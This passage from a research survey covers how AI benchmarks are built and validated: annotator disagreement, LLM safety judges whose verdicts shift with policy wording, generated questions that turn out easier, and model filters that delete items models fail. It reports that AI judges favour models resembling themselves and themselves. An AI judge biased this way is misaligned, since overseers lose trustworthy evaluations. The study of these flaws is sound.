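Some disagreement is noise, though. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. They distinguish this random variation from systematic variation, such as differences between political groups in what they consider toxic. A benchmark builder can find out which kind dominates by having the same annotators label the same items again. Disagreements caused by slips should mostly disappear, while differences of opinion should persist.

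Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, show what ambiguous items can add to a safety test. They studied language models that judge whether an AI agent has broken a written policy. Their main data came from ASSEBench, where each record has one human label under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a record ambiguous if its two labels differ, as they do for about 10 percent of the records.

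When a lenient policy replaced a strict one, Gemini 3 Flash changed its verdict on 50 percent of the ambiguous records and 30 percent of the clear ones. The other three judges in the main study also changed a larger share of verdicts on ambiguous records than on clear ones, by 3 to 11 percentage points, but these gaps could be due to chance because there were only 50 ambiguous records per judge. A benchmark without ambiguous records would probably understate how much verdicts depend on the strictness of the policy.

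Weng and colleagues also found a different fault, which appeared even on clear records. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which should not affect any verdict. After subtracting the changes that occur when rerunning the same prompt, rewording altered 2.7 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on clear records and 3.8 percent on ambiguous ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 3.7 and 3.3 percent. Limiting a benchmark to clear cases would therefore not make these judges reliable.

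### Alternatives to discarding disputed items

Weng and colleagues themselves required unanimity to confirm that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning. Three annotators had to agree on six aspects, including the policy's scope and exceptions, and 97 percent of the rewordings passed at the first attempt. The team had a model rewrite the rest until they passed, so the test lost no items. This works when a disputed item is just badly written, but it would not preserve borderline cases, because a rewrite that satisfies everyone may no longer be borderline.

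Another option is to settle the disagreements. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, reviewers examined the unresolved cases among 251 sampled items and dropped only eight. Four had no clear user request, and four had more than one defensible label. Of the 243 items they kept, 165 had unanimous labels, so requiring unanimity would have removed another 78. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar approach to auditing SWE-Bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and escalated their disagreements for further investigation.

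A builder can also publish the disputed items separately, with the annotators' votes. Sultan and colleagues released the candidates that did not make the gold set, partly because the differences in judgement might interest other researchers. Anyone who wants a test with more far analogies could start with the 108 candidates that two of the three workers accepted.

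## CondaQA and DROP: generated questions that were valid but easier

A benchmark builder can have people check every generated item and still get an easier test than people would have written. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (2024) rebuild parts of CondaQA and DROP, two human-written reading tests. One of the three researchers approved every generated item used to score models, and crowd workers supplied the answers. The generated items are therefore gold, so unchecked labels can't explain the results, as they might for SEAHateCheck's silver set.

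### Negation, numbers and contrast sets

Both tests give a model a Wikipedia passage and a question about it. CondaQA (2022) asks what follows from a negated statement. One passage reports that William Foster, a former president of Reed College, composed its school song, which "is rarely heard today". The question asks whether Foster's estate would now be earning noticeable royalties if he had copyrighted the song. The passage doesn't mention royalties, so the reader has to infer that a rarely heard song earns little.

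A model could also get this right by luck, since most CondaQA answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know". The people who wrote CondaQA therefore made three edited versions of each passage:

| Version | What the passage says about the song | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | It is rarely heard today | No |
| Paraphrase edit | It is seldom heard today | No |
| Scope edit | It is popular now but was rarely heard in Foster's time | Yes |
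| Affirmative edit | It was an immediate success and the college still uses it | Yes |

A contrast set is a group of near-identical items with different right answers. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every item correctly. A model that always says "no" would get two of these four items right but score zero for consistency.

DROP (2019) asks about quantities. One passage lists auction prices for paintings by Jean-Michel Basquiat, including $14.6 million in 2007 and $13,522,500 in 2008, and the question asks for the difference. A compositional edit adds a step to the question, such as how much more a painting sold for $57.3 million in 2016 fetched than the other two combined:

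57,300,000 − (14,600,000 + 13,522,500) = 29,177,500

A temporal edit changes the order of events in the passage.

### From guidelines to prompts

Gill and colleagues began with prompts based on the instructions given to CondaQA's and DROP's human writers. One researcher judged 16 outputs from each promising prompt against the original guidelines. The prompts based on human instructions worked badly, and when one asked for a question and all its edits in turn, none of the 16 scope edits was valid. The first prompts the team wrote from scratch were not much better for questions, with 37.5 percent valid for CondaQA and 25 percent for DROP.

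Breaking the task into steps helped. For CondaQA, the prompt had the model identify what the passage negates, undo the negation and consider what the negation implies before writing a question.

The other big improvement came from over-generating and filtering. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight candidate questions per passage, and a separate model call checked each requirement. For CondaQA, one call checked that the question was about the negated statement, and another checked that it did not simply repeat the negation. For DROP, the checks included whether the question needed more than one part of the passage and could be answered without outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport. The first candidate to pass every check went into the dataset.

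The candidates and the filters do different jobs. Suppose that a quarter of candidates are valid, and that the filters pass 80 percent of the valid ones and 10 percent of the rest. The share of valid questions among those that pass is

0.25 × 0.80 / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.73

With only one candidate question per passage, 72.5 percent of passages would have no question left. With eight, that falls to 0.725⁸, or 8 percent. Extra candidates give more passages a question, but only a better prompt or better filters make the questions more valid.

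Validity reached 72.8 percent for CondaQA questions in a sample of 114. For the other items, the small samples were a mixed guide to the larger ones:

| Generated item | Valid in the last sample of 16 | Valid in a sample of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| DROP questions | 100% | 88.7% |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 100% | 96.5% |
| CondaQA scope edits | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 100% | 98.2% |
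| DROP compositional edits | 81.2% | 65.0% |
| DROP temporal edits | 87.5% | 86.0% |

Even if all 16 items in a sample are valid, the true validity rate could be as low as 83 percent. Choosing the prompt that did best on 16 items also favours prompts that did well by chance, which a fresh sample will reveal.

A complete CondaQA contrast set needs a valid question and three valid edits. If faults are independent, about 61 percent of the generated sets would be fully valid (0.728 × 0.965 × 0.886 × 0.982).

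### What researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 language researchers and doctoral students to imagine that they were building a benchmark. For each pair of one human-written and one generated item, in random order, they chose the one that better fitted the specification. The study cost $256 at $16 an hour, or about an hour per person. Converted from the published percentages, the results were:

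| | Generated better | Human better | Equally good | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| CondaQA edits | 31 | 23 | 30 | 9 |
| DROP questions | 8 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| DROP compositional edits | 6 | 11 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 56 | 50 | 66 | 16 |

(One published row adds up to only 91 percent. The counts assume that 20.0 in that row is a misprint for 29.0.)

Gill and colleagues conclude that the researchers generally preferred the generated edits. Over all items, however, the generated edits won 56 comparisons and lost 50, which is close to a tie. Their lead is larger in a second analysis, limited to cases where both the researcher and one of the paper's authors considered the generated item valid, but that analysis excludes the bad generated items while keeping the bad human ones.

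The generated items did well mainly because they followed the guidelines more literally than the human writers, who interpreted the definitions loosely and sometimes added flourishes. In the affirmative edit about the school song, for example, "often heard today" would have been enough, but the writer also made the song an immediate success. An addition like that can look like a mistake next to a plainer edit.

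The study also shows how uncertain judgements of validity are. The researchers called 20 of the 31 generated CondaQA questions valid, and the author called 24 valid. They agreed on only 17 of the 31, when about 18 agreements would be expected by chance. The 72.8 percent figure depends on that one author's judgement, and another judge might well have approved different questions.

### How much easier the generated questions were

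To get reliable answers for scoring models on the new questions, Gill and colleagues recruited 59 people through the survey platform Prolific and paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers, or about $1.40 each. Three people answered each item, at a cost of about $4.20, and the researchers kept an item if at least two agreed. This left 59 CondaQA questions, 44 of them with all three edits, and 66 DROP questions.

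The comparison used human-written questions about the same passages. The table gives each model's score on the human-written questions first and the generated questions second. DROP scores are F1 values, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the expected answer.

| Human / generated | CondaQA questions | CondaQA full contrast sets | DROP questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.9 / 79.7 | 40.5 / 44.5 | 61.7 / 83.0 |
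| GPT-4o | 70.5 / 78.3 | 32.6 / 50.9 | 62.8 / 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 68.5 / 83.4 | 40.5 / 47.3 | 75.2 / 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 / 80.3 | 41.9 / 44.1 | 73.2 / 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 / 81.7 | 54.0 / 39.5 | 71.9 / 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 81.4 / 81.4 | 53.0 / 40.9 | 52.8 / 75.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 69.5 / 78.3 | 40.9 / 44.5 | 57.1 / 77.9 |
| Average | 71.6 / 80.4 | 43.3 / 44.5 | 65.0 / 84.8 |

On single questions, every model except Llama 3.3 did better on the generated version of CondaQA, and all seven did much better on the generated version of DROP. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the generated questions, gained less than average on CondaQA and only slightly more than average on DROP, so an advantage on its own questions explains little of the gap.

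The full contrast sets for CondaQA were about equally hard in both versions, though Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the generated sets, partly because they had more trouble with the generated affirmative edits. Gill and colleagues looked through these models' answers and found no pattern to explain it.

The samples are small. With 59 questions in each version of CondaQA, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 15 points, so GPT-4o's gain of 8 points could be due to the particular questions used. The paper's significance tests account for variation between repeated runs on the same questions, but a different set of 59 could change the scores by more than that. Six of the seven models moved in the same direction, but they all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

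The gains on DROP are too large to dismiss this way, but the human questions in that comparison were unusually hard. Gill and colleagues used only questions for which people had already written a compositional edit. GPT-4o scored 62.8 on these, 83.9 on the generated questions and 83.1 on 1,000 questions from DROP's ordinary test set, so the generated questions were about as hard for it as typical DROP questions.

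Gill and colleagues concluded that numerical answers didn't explain why the human sample was harder. Numbers made up 77 percent of its answers, compared with 61.6 percent in the full test set, but the generated questions were easier even though 96.6 percent of them had numerical answers. Passage difficulty can't be the reason either, since both versions used the same passages. Perhaps the people who wrote the compositional edits tended to pick questions that were already complicated. Researchers could test this by drawing human questions at random from the same passages, since some DROP passages have as many as 70.

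### The order of the models

Gill and colleagues warn that models ranked differently on the generated version of CondaQA than on the human one. o3-mini rose from sixth place on the human questions to first on the generated ones, and Llama 3.3 fell from first to third. Spearman's rank correlation between the two versions, calculated here from the published scores, is about −0.2 for single questions and −0.97 for full contrast sets, an almost complete reversal. That reversal may not repeat with other items, since only about five sets separate first and last place on the generated version, but there is no sign that the two versions rank models similarly.

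For DROP, the rank correlation is 0.96. The average score rose by 20 points, but only Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swapped ranks.

The difference probably comes from how far apart the models' scores were on the human-written questions. On DROP, they ranged over 22 points. On CondaQA, six of the seven models were within 7 points of each other, so results on a few questions could change their order. An easier generated test may still separate strong models from weak ones but be of little use for choosing between models with similar scores.

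### Did the filters make the questions easier?

Gill and colleagues suspect that their step-by-step prompts and filters made the generated questions more likely to be valid but also easier. A model has to understand a question to check it, so if the question depends on an inference that GPT-4 Turbo can't follow, a filter may reject it as irrelevant or unanswerable.

Suppose half of the valid candidates are hard, and the filters pass 90 percent of the easy ones but only 50 percent of the hard ones. The share of hard questions among the valid ones that pass would be

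0.50 × 0.50 / (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.36

or 36 percent instead of 50. Taking the first candidate that passes does nothing to correct this, because the procedure never looks for the hardest one.

The study did not compare the difficulty of questions that passed and failed the filters, so it remains only a suspicion that the filters removed harder questions. The grammar benchmark BLiMP does provide direct evidence that a model-based filter can remove hard items. Researchers could test the suspicion on CondaQA by having people identify the valid questions among the rejected candidates and then scoring models on them.

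The human questions may also have been harder because they were more elaborate. The human-written CondaQA questions were considerably longer than the generated ones, whereas in the hate speech tests the generated text was usually longer. The school song question is 28 words long and asks the reader to imagine a copyright that never existed. A guideline that calls for a question about an implication does not require anything so complicated, so a model that follows it literally may produce something simpler.

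### Questions written from documents

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) report that some generated benchmarks match human ones well. In their method, a model reads a section of a document, lists topics an expert should know, and writes one question per topic with an answer and a justification. The models being tested then answer the questions without seeing the document.

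That last step gives the generator an advantage it lacked in CondaQA and DROP, where the model under test read the same passage as the generator, so the difficulty had to come from the reasoning. A plain question about an obscure fact can be hard here because the model cannot see the answer.

Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of twelve existing question sets, had several models write new questions from them, and tested 13 models on the human and generated versions. Besides rank correlation, they used Pearson correlation, which shows how closely the accuracies on the two versions follow a straight line. Neither detects a test that is too easy by the same amount for every model. For multiple-choice questions, the results depended heavily on the generator:

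| Generator | Correlation of accuracies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Questions from five generators mixed | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| phi-4 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 |

GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that all the models scored near 100 percent. Like some other generators, it wrote very long questions, which models tended to answer more accurately. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the extra detail gives away information related to the answer. For example, one generated question asks when French naval deployments defended the fortress of Louisbourg, and adds that the fortress was on Cape Breton Island and that its defence secured the approaches to Quebec, which gives a model two more clues to the date.

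Long questions were easier in this study, while the longer, human-written questions in CondaQA were harder. Extra words can make a question harder by adding a step to the reasoning, as a hypothetical about copyright does, or easier by helping the model find the fact, as a description of the fortress does.

The good results have three caveats. Llama 4 Maverick, the best generator of multiple-choice questions, had also rewritten most of the human questions to make sense without the passage, though Majurski and Matuszek got similar results with two other rewriters. For open-ended questions, the rank correlation for the five mixed generators dropped from 0.91 to 0.61. The 13 models also ranged from very small to very large, which makes them easier to rank correctly, as with DROP.

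In a further test, Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from six textbooks to imitate parts of MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark of academic knowledge. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83. They read 120 of the questions and found errors in nine, or 7.5 percent. They caution that the method is not yet suitable for testing the most capable models.

### Can models judge how hard a question is?

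A builder who wants harder questions could ask a model to rate the difficulty of each candidate and keep those it rates hardest. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tested how well models judge difficulty on 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a college admission test of reading and writing, each labelled easy, medium or hard. They scored the models with a weighted kappa that penalises confusing easy with hard four times as heavily as confusing neighbouring levels.

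The best language model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.578, while ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the team had trained on some of the questions, reached 0.625. All the language models had trouble recognising hard questions, and the more recent GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. More capable models may rate more questions as easy, but the labels describe difficulty for students, and a question that is hard for students may not be hard for a model.

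Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, measured difficulty for models instead. Their system, BenchMaker, generates a benchmark from a short description of what to test. When they asked the generator, GPT-4o mini, to rate its own questions, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.089 with how often 21 models failed them. They then had GPT-4o mini answer each question several times and used its error rate as the estimate:

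estimated difficulty = attempts that differ from the expected answer / all attempts

This raised the correlation to 0.415. GPT-4o mini was a poor judge of difficulty, but its own failures were moderately informative.

### Can models write harder questions?

Gill and colleagues doubted that benchmark builders could easily generate harder questions, because each new prompt would need another round of validity checks, human answers and model scores. Selecting questions because models fail them can also make a benchmark less natural.

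BenchMaker runs a similar cycle without people, at about half a cent per question. It shows the generator the hardest questions so far, measured by the generator's own errors, and prompts it to write a harder one. It also has the generator list strategies for making questions difficult, such as requiring more steps. Yuan and colleagues added these components one at a time to a generator of maths questions and measured how often the 21 models answered questions in the hardest subset wrongly. OpenAI's o3-mini rated the labels on a scale where the human benchmark, MATH, scores 1.

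| Version of the generator | Error rate on the hardest subset | Label correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt with measures for variety | 0.548 | 0.660 |
| Adds self-correction at each step | 0.481 | 0.928 |
| Adds a check of disputed labels | 0.434 | 0.987 |
| Adds hard questions as examples | 0.601 | 0.971 |
| Adds strategies for difficulty | 0.650 | 0.922 |
| Human benchmark (MATH) | | 1.000 |

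MATH's hardest subset had an error rate of 0.652, almost the same as the finished generator's. So a builder can make generated questions harder by explicitly asking for difficulty, which Gill and colleagues did not do.

The middle rows show why a high error rate can mislead. Difficulty appeared to fall as the labels improved, probably because models had been marked wrong for correct answers. Self-correction may also have removed some hard questions, since the generator starts again whenever it flags an error. The check of disputed labels discards no questions, so the loss of hard questions can't explain the second fall. The check compares the existing solution with the generator's most common answer and keeps whichever the generator judges better. This will usually correct a wrong label, but it could also replace a right one with a mistake the generator often makes.

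In the last two steps, difficulty rose while label correctness fell from 0.987 to 0.922, so some of the added difficulty may again come from wrong labels. Yuan and colleagues read 80 of the finished questions and found three with wrong labels and three that were confusing. They generated the questions with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024, and current models may make fewer such mistakes.

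Wrong labels also inflate BenchMaker's difficulty estimates for individual questions, so it may show the generator a mislabelled easy question as an example of a hard one. A builder who can check only some of the questions by hand should include many that the model rates hardest, because wrong labels will tend to be concentrated there.

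## BLiMP: a language model filter that removes the items models fail

Gill and colleagues suspected that their model-based filters had removed the harder questions, but they had no human verdicts on the rejected ones. Some grammar tests include several people's judgements of each item, so the effect can be checked directly there. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had language models validate items that people had already judged. The models missed most of the bad items in BLiMP, an English grammar benchmark, and the good items they flagged as bad tended to be ones that other language models fail.

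### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, so that one is acceptable and the other is not. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, give this example:

- The cats annoy Tim.
- The cats annoys Tim.

The test compares the probabilities a model gives the two sentences in a pair, without asking it a question. A sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, the same sum used to calculate perplexity. The model gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher score. Suppose that after "The cats" the model gives "annoy" a probability of 1 in 500 and "annoys" 1 in 10,000. If the remaining tokens add the same amount to both scores, it gets the pair right. Guessing would get 50 percent of pairs right.

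BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of about 3,000 words. Some of the sentences are implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the comparison still works. It is a more serious problem if native speakers don't perceive the intended contrast between the two sentences.

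Warstadt and colleagues had 20 crowd workers judge each of five pairs per set. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4 percent of the pairs, and individual workers did so in 88.6 percent of their judgements. At five cents each, the 6,700 judgements cost about $335 but covered only 0.5 percent of the benchmark. Three judgements on every pair would have cost about $10,000, so a language model that could validate the pairs would save a good deal of money.

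### How the study worked

Tang and Qu used 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by 19 to 21 people, and 1,693 pairs from a Quebec French test, each judged by 12. In *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) took the French pairs from a government language guide that marks right and wrong usage.

A pair's support is the share of judges who chose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu counted a pair as rejected if its support was 50 percent or less. Under this rule, judges rejected 19 BLiMP pairs (5.5 percent) and 112 French pairs (6.6 percent). A rejected pair may still be valid, since the judges may speak a different dialect from the one the builder had in mind.

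Three models then validated every pair: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. Each did so in two ways:

- **Forced choice:** the model sees both sentences and picks the more natural one. It flags the pair if it picks the unintended sentence.
- **Rating:** the model rates each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other one in the same request. It flags the pair unless the intended sentence gets the higher rating, so a tie counts as a flag.

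A majority vote of the three forced-choice models made a seventh validator.

For comparison, Tang and Qu formed human panels from the existing judgements. They shuffled each pair's judges, made panels of the first one, three and five judges, and used the remaining judges to decide whether the pair was good. Otherwise, a panel would partly be compared with its own votes. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times and scored the models against the same held-out judges.

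They also set the main measures and the criteria for success before they had any validator output, and did so again before scoring the models under test. Otherwise, with seven validators and ten tested models, they could have picked the most striking comparison after seeing the results.

### High agreement, few bad pairs caught

On BLiMP, the forced-choice models agreed with the held-out majority more often than a panel of five people did, yet they caught far fewer of the rejected pairs than one person:

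| Validator on BLiMP | Agreement with the majority | Rejected pairs caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three judges | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five judges | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Models, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| Models, rating | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

Agreement can be high because bad pairs are rare. Take an invented set of 1,000 pairs, of which 55 are bad:

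| Validator | Bad pairs caught | Good pairs flagged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every pair | 0 of 55 | 0 of 945 | 94.5% |
| Rarely flags anything | 5 of 55 | 10 of 945 | 94.0% |
| Flags more freely | 26 of 55 | 104 of 945 | 86.7% |

The first validator is useless but has the highest agreement. The third resembles a single human judge, who finds nearly half of the bad pairs but also wrongly flags many good ones. Reporting only that a model agrees with people 95 percent of the time therefore doesn't show that the model can find bad items.

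Larger human panels caught no more of the rejected pairs than a single judge did, though they raised fewer false alarms. People were probably split almost evenly on many of these pairs, so extra votes would do little to settle them.

The forced-choice models did better in French, where they caught 38 to 46 percent of the rejected pairs, compared with 50 percent for one judge. No model validator matched the three-judge panel's F1 on either test. On BLiMP, the best validator had an F1 of 0.254 and the panel 0.331, but with only 19 rejected pairs, the true difference could plausibly favour either. By the criteria set in advance, Tang and Qu counted this as only a "weak pass" for their hypothesis.

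Two remedies helped little. In one, the models were given the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. They then caught 28 to 40 percent of BLiMP's rejected pairs but produced more false alarms, and their F1 was at best about equal to one judge's.

The other was the majority vote, which caught only 11 percent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a likely reason in a different task, choosing the better of two responses. The errors of three leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.56. By the correction that applied to SynthAVE's judges, their three votes were worth

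3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

independent ones.

### The flagged pairs are the ones models fail

As with GPT-HateCheck's filter, false alarms matter most if they fall on particular kinds of item. To find out whether they did, Tang and Qu scored ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on both tests. They considered only the pairs that people support and calculated, for each model,

gap = accuracy on flagged pairs − accuracy on accepted pairs

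A gap of zero would mean that the validator flags good pairs regardless of how hard they are for the model. The main test used Gemini's ratings as the filter, a choice made in advance, and the gap averaged −18.9 points (95 percent interval: −22.1 to −15.8). The gap was negative for all 70 combinations of tested model and validator. Doubtful labels are unlikely to explain this, because the gap was still −16.4 points among pairs that at least three quarters of the judges supported.

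The average mostly reflects French, which supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs used to calculate it. For BLiMP alone, the gap was −15.7, with a wide interval from −28.9 to −2.7.

Deleting everything that Gemini flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. Part of that rise is legitimate, because some of the deleted pairs really were bad. The published averages for French show how much:

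| French pairs | Number | Average accuracy of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| People support, Gemini accepts | 1,240 | 88% |
| People support, Gemini flags | 341 | 69% |
| People reject | 112 | 47% |
| All | 1,693 | 82% |

Gemini flagged 85 of the 112 rejected pairs. Deleting only those would have raised average accuracy from 81.9 to about 83.9 percent. Deleting the 341 good pairs as well raised it to 87.8 percent, so about two thirds of the increase came from deleting good pairs.

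In BLiMP, the filter removed only 31 pairs, and average accuracy afterwards was 80.2 percent, the same as after removing the 19 pairs that people rejected. The English scores were therefore no more inflated than they would have been after human filtering, although the filter often removed the wrong pairs.

At most 2 of the 45 pairs of models changed order between the unfiltered, human-filtered and model-filtered versions, so a builder who only wants to know which model is better could use any of the three. But the model-filtered French test makes every model look closer to mastering the grammar than it is.

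### People also flag hard pairs

A pair that confuses one person may be hard for everyone, models included. Tang and Qu checked this by treating human judges as filters too, and found that the pairs they flagged were also harder for the tested models. The effect of deleting flagged pairs depends on how many there are as well as on how hard they are:

rise in accuracy = share flagged × size of the gap

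The last column below applies this formula to the published figures for pairs that the held-out judges support.

| Who flags the pair | Share flagged | Gap in points | Rise in points after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 11.4% | −13.7 | 1.6 |
| Majority of three judges | 5.9% | −21.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini, forced choice | 4.6% | −30.4 | 1.4 |
| Majority of three models | 4.3% | −32.2 | 1.4 |
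| Gemini, rating | 19.4% | −19.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 24.6% | −18.9 | 4.6 |

All seven validators flagged pairs that were harder for the tested models than the pairs one judge flagged. Compared with three judges, only the four forced-choice validators had a clearly larger gap, though for one of them the difference could be due to chance.

But forced choice flags so few pairs that it inflates the scores about as little as three human judges do. Its main fault is leaving most of BLiMP's bad pairs in the benchmark. Rating catches more of them but also deletes at least a fifth of the good pairs, disproportionately hard ones.

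### The Dutch replication

After seeing these results, Tang and Qu repeated the study on 756 pairs from the Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL. They used the same validators, tested models and criteria, and finalized the translated prompts before running anything. Dutch speakers had rated sentences individually on a seven-point scale, so a pair's support here is how often the acceptable sentence has the higher rating when one rating of each sentence is drawn at random.

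The gap was −13.4 points (interval −21.1 to −5.4) and was negative for all ten models tested. Deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than deleting random pairs. The effect therefore appeared in a third language and with a different kind of human judgement.

The comparison with human raters gave a weaker result. Pairs flagged by one human rater had a gap of −8.5 points, and only one of the seven model validators was clearly worse than that. In Dutch, as in English, the model-filtered and human-filtered versions gave almost the same average accuracy, so French is the only one of the three tests in which the model filter inflated scores more than human filtering did. Gemini flagged 25 percent of the French pairs but only 9 percent of the English and Dutch ones.

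The French source may partly explain the gap. Its guide discourages words borrowed from English, and Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences are often a matter of style. Their judges were trained students who chose the better-written sentence, whereas Gemini rated each sentence's acceptability, so some of the flags may reflect a different standard. But no single type of pair accounts for the gap, which stayed between −17.5 and −20.3 points when any one type was left out.

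### How shared preferences bias the filter

One French pair is about a painter who makes good use of oil, acrylic and watercolour. The intended sentence uses "matériaux" for these, and the other uses "médiums". Eleven of the twelve judges chose "matériaux". All seven validators flagged the pair, and eight of the ten tested models gave the "médiums" sentence the higher probability. Deleting the pair would remove a failure from eight models' results, even though people had no trouble with it.

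The validator and the tested models probably learned from similar text and so assign low probability to the same sentences. The filter then selects items based on the outcome that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 valid pairs, and a filter deletes 10. If the deletions are unrelated to the model's failures, about 2 of the 10 will be failures, and accuracy stays at 72 out of 90, or 80 percent. If the filter tends to reject the pairs that the model fails, and 6 of the 10 are failures, the same model's accuracy rises to 76 out of 90, or 84 percent.

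Tang and Qu did not test this explanation directly, but other studies make it plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the correct ones, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because they got credit for repeating that model's mistakes.

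*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that most models acting as judges favoured text with lower perplexity, apparently whether or not they had written it. Later work suggests perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference.

Tang and Qu name rare words as one likely source of the shared preferences, but rare words probably explain little of the gap. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets with common, rare and very rare words. Very rare words made sentences much less probable but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, since they affect both sentences in a pair. The losses were concentrated in contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object.

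It is also unclear how far the result extends to models larger than 9 billion parameters. Larger models still have failures that a filter could hide. Beauchemin and colleagues found that a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got only 60 percent of the pairs about stranded prepositions right, while people got 84 percent. If better models share more errors with the validators, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, the gap could grow. But researchers can't score most closed models this way, because the companies don't release the probabilities.

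### Where the bias should carry over

The risk is greatest when validating an item is much like answering it. In a forced-choice check, the validator picks one of two sentences, as the tested model in effect does. Labels for offensiveness, the quality of an analogy or the better of two responses also depend on judgement, so a validator and a tested model can share a preference that people don't. GPT-HateCheck's entailment filter has some of this risk because it judges whether a message is hateful.

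The bias should be weaker when something other than a model's preference determines the answer, such as running a program or recalculating a sum. A validator may still reject problems it can't solve, but the benchmark's builder can detect this by checking the rejected items against those results.

It also depends on how much the particular models' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues compared leading models with small open ones on the choice between two responses and found a correlation of only 0.07 between their errors. A leading model filtering that task would probably remove few extra failures of the small models. Tang and Qu's validators were also far more capable than the models they tested, but the two groups' errors on grammar overlapped substantially. Choosing a validator from another company is not a reliable safeguard, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*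 (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even when the judge itself was excluded from the ranking.

A benchmark builder can measure the overlap by having people judge a sample of flagged and accepted items, then comparing the tested model's accuracy on the good items in each group. With 100 good items per group and accuracies like the French ones, the margin of error for one model's gap would be about 11 points, small enough to detect a gap of 19 points.

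Model failures can still help find wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks items by how strongly the combined answers of many models suggest that the label is wrong. Of the 200 top-ranked items, 92 to 95 percent were mislabelled, depending on the settings. In contrast, people rejected only 20 percent of the French pairs that Gemini flagged. An auditor with a ranking can stop after the clearest cases, whereas Gemini's rule also flagged every tie.

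### Sending flagged items to people

Tang and Qu recommend having people judge the flagged pairs instead of deleting them. In French, people would have to read 426 pairs, a quarter of the set, and would find at most 85 of the 112 they reject. In BLiMP, they would read only 31 pairs but find at most 8 of the 19 they reject. The method keeps the hard valid pairs, but bad pairs that the model accepts also stay in the benchmark.

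*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, filters in the opposite direction. Four models answered 2,200 generated questions, and people reviewed the 1,013 that at most two of the models got right. This keeps hard questions and lets people remove faulty ones. But it still selects questions by the outcome being measured, so the finished test will tend to be especially hard for the four screening models and others like them.

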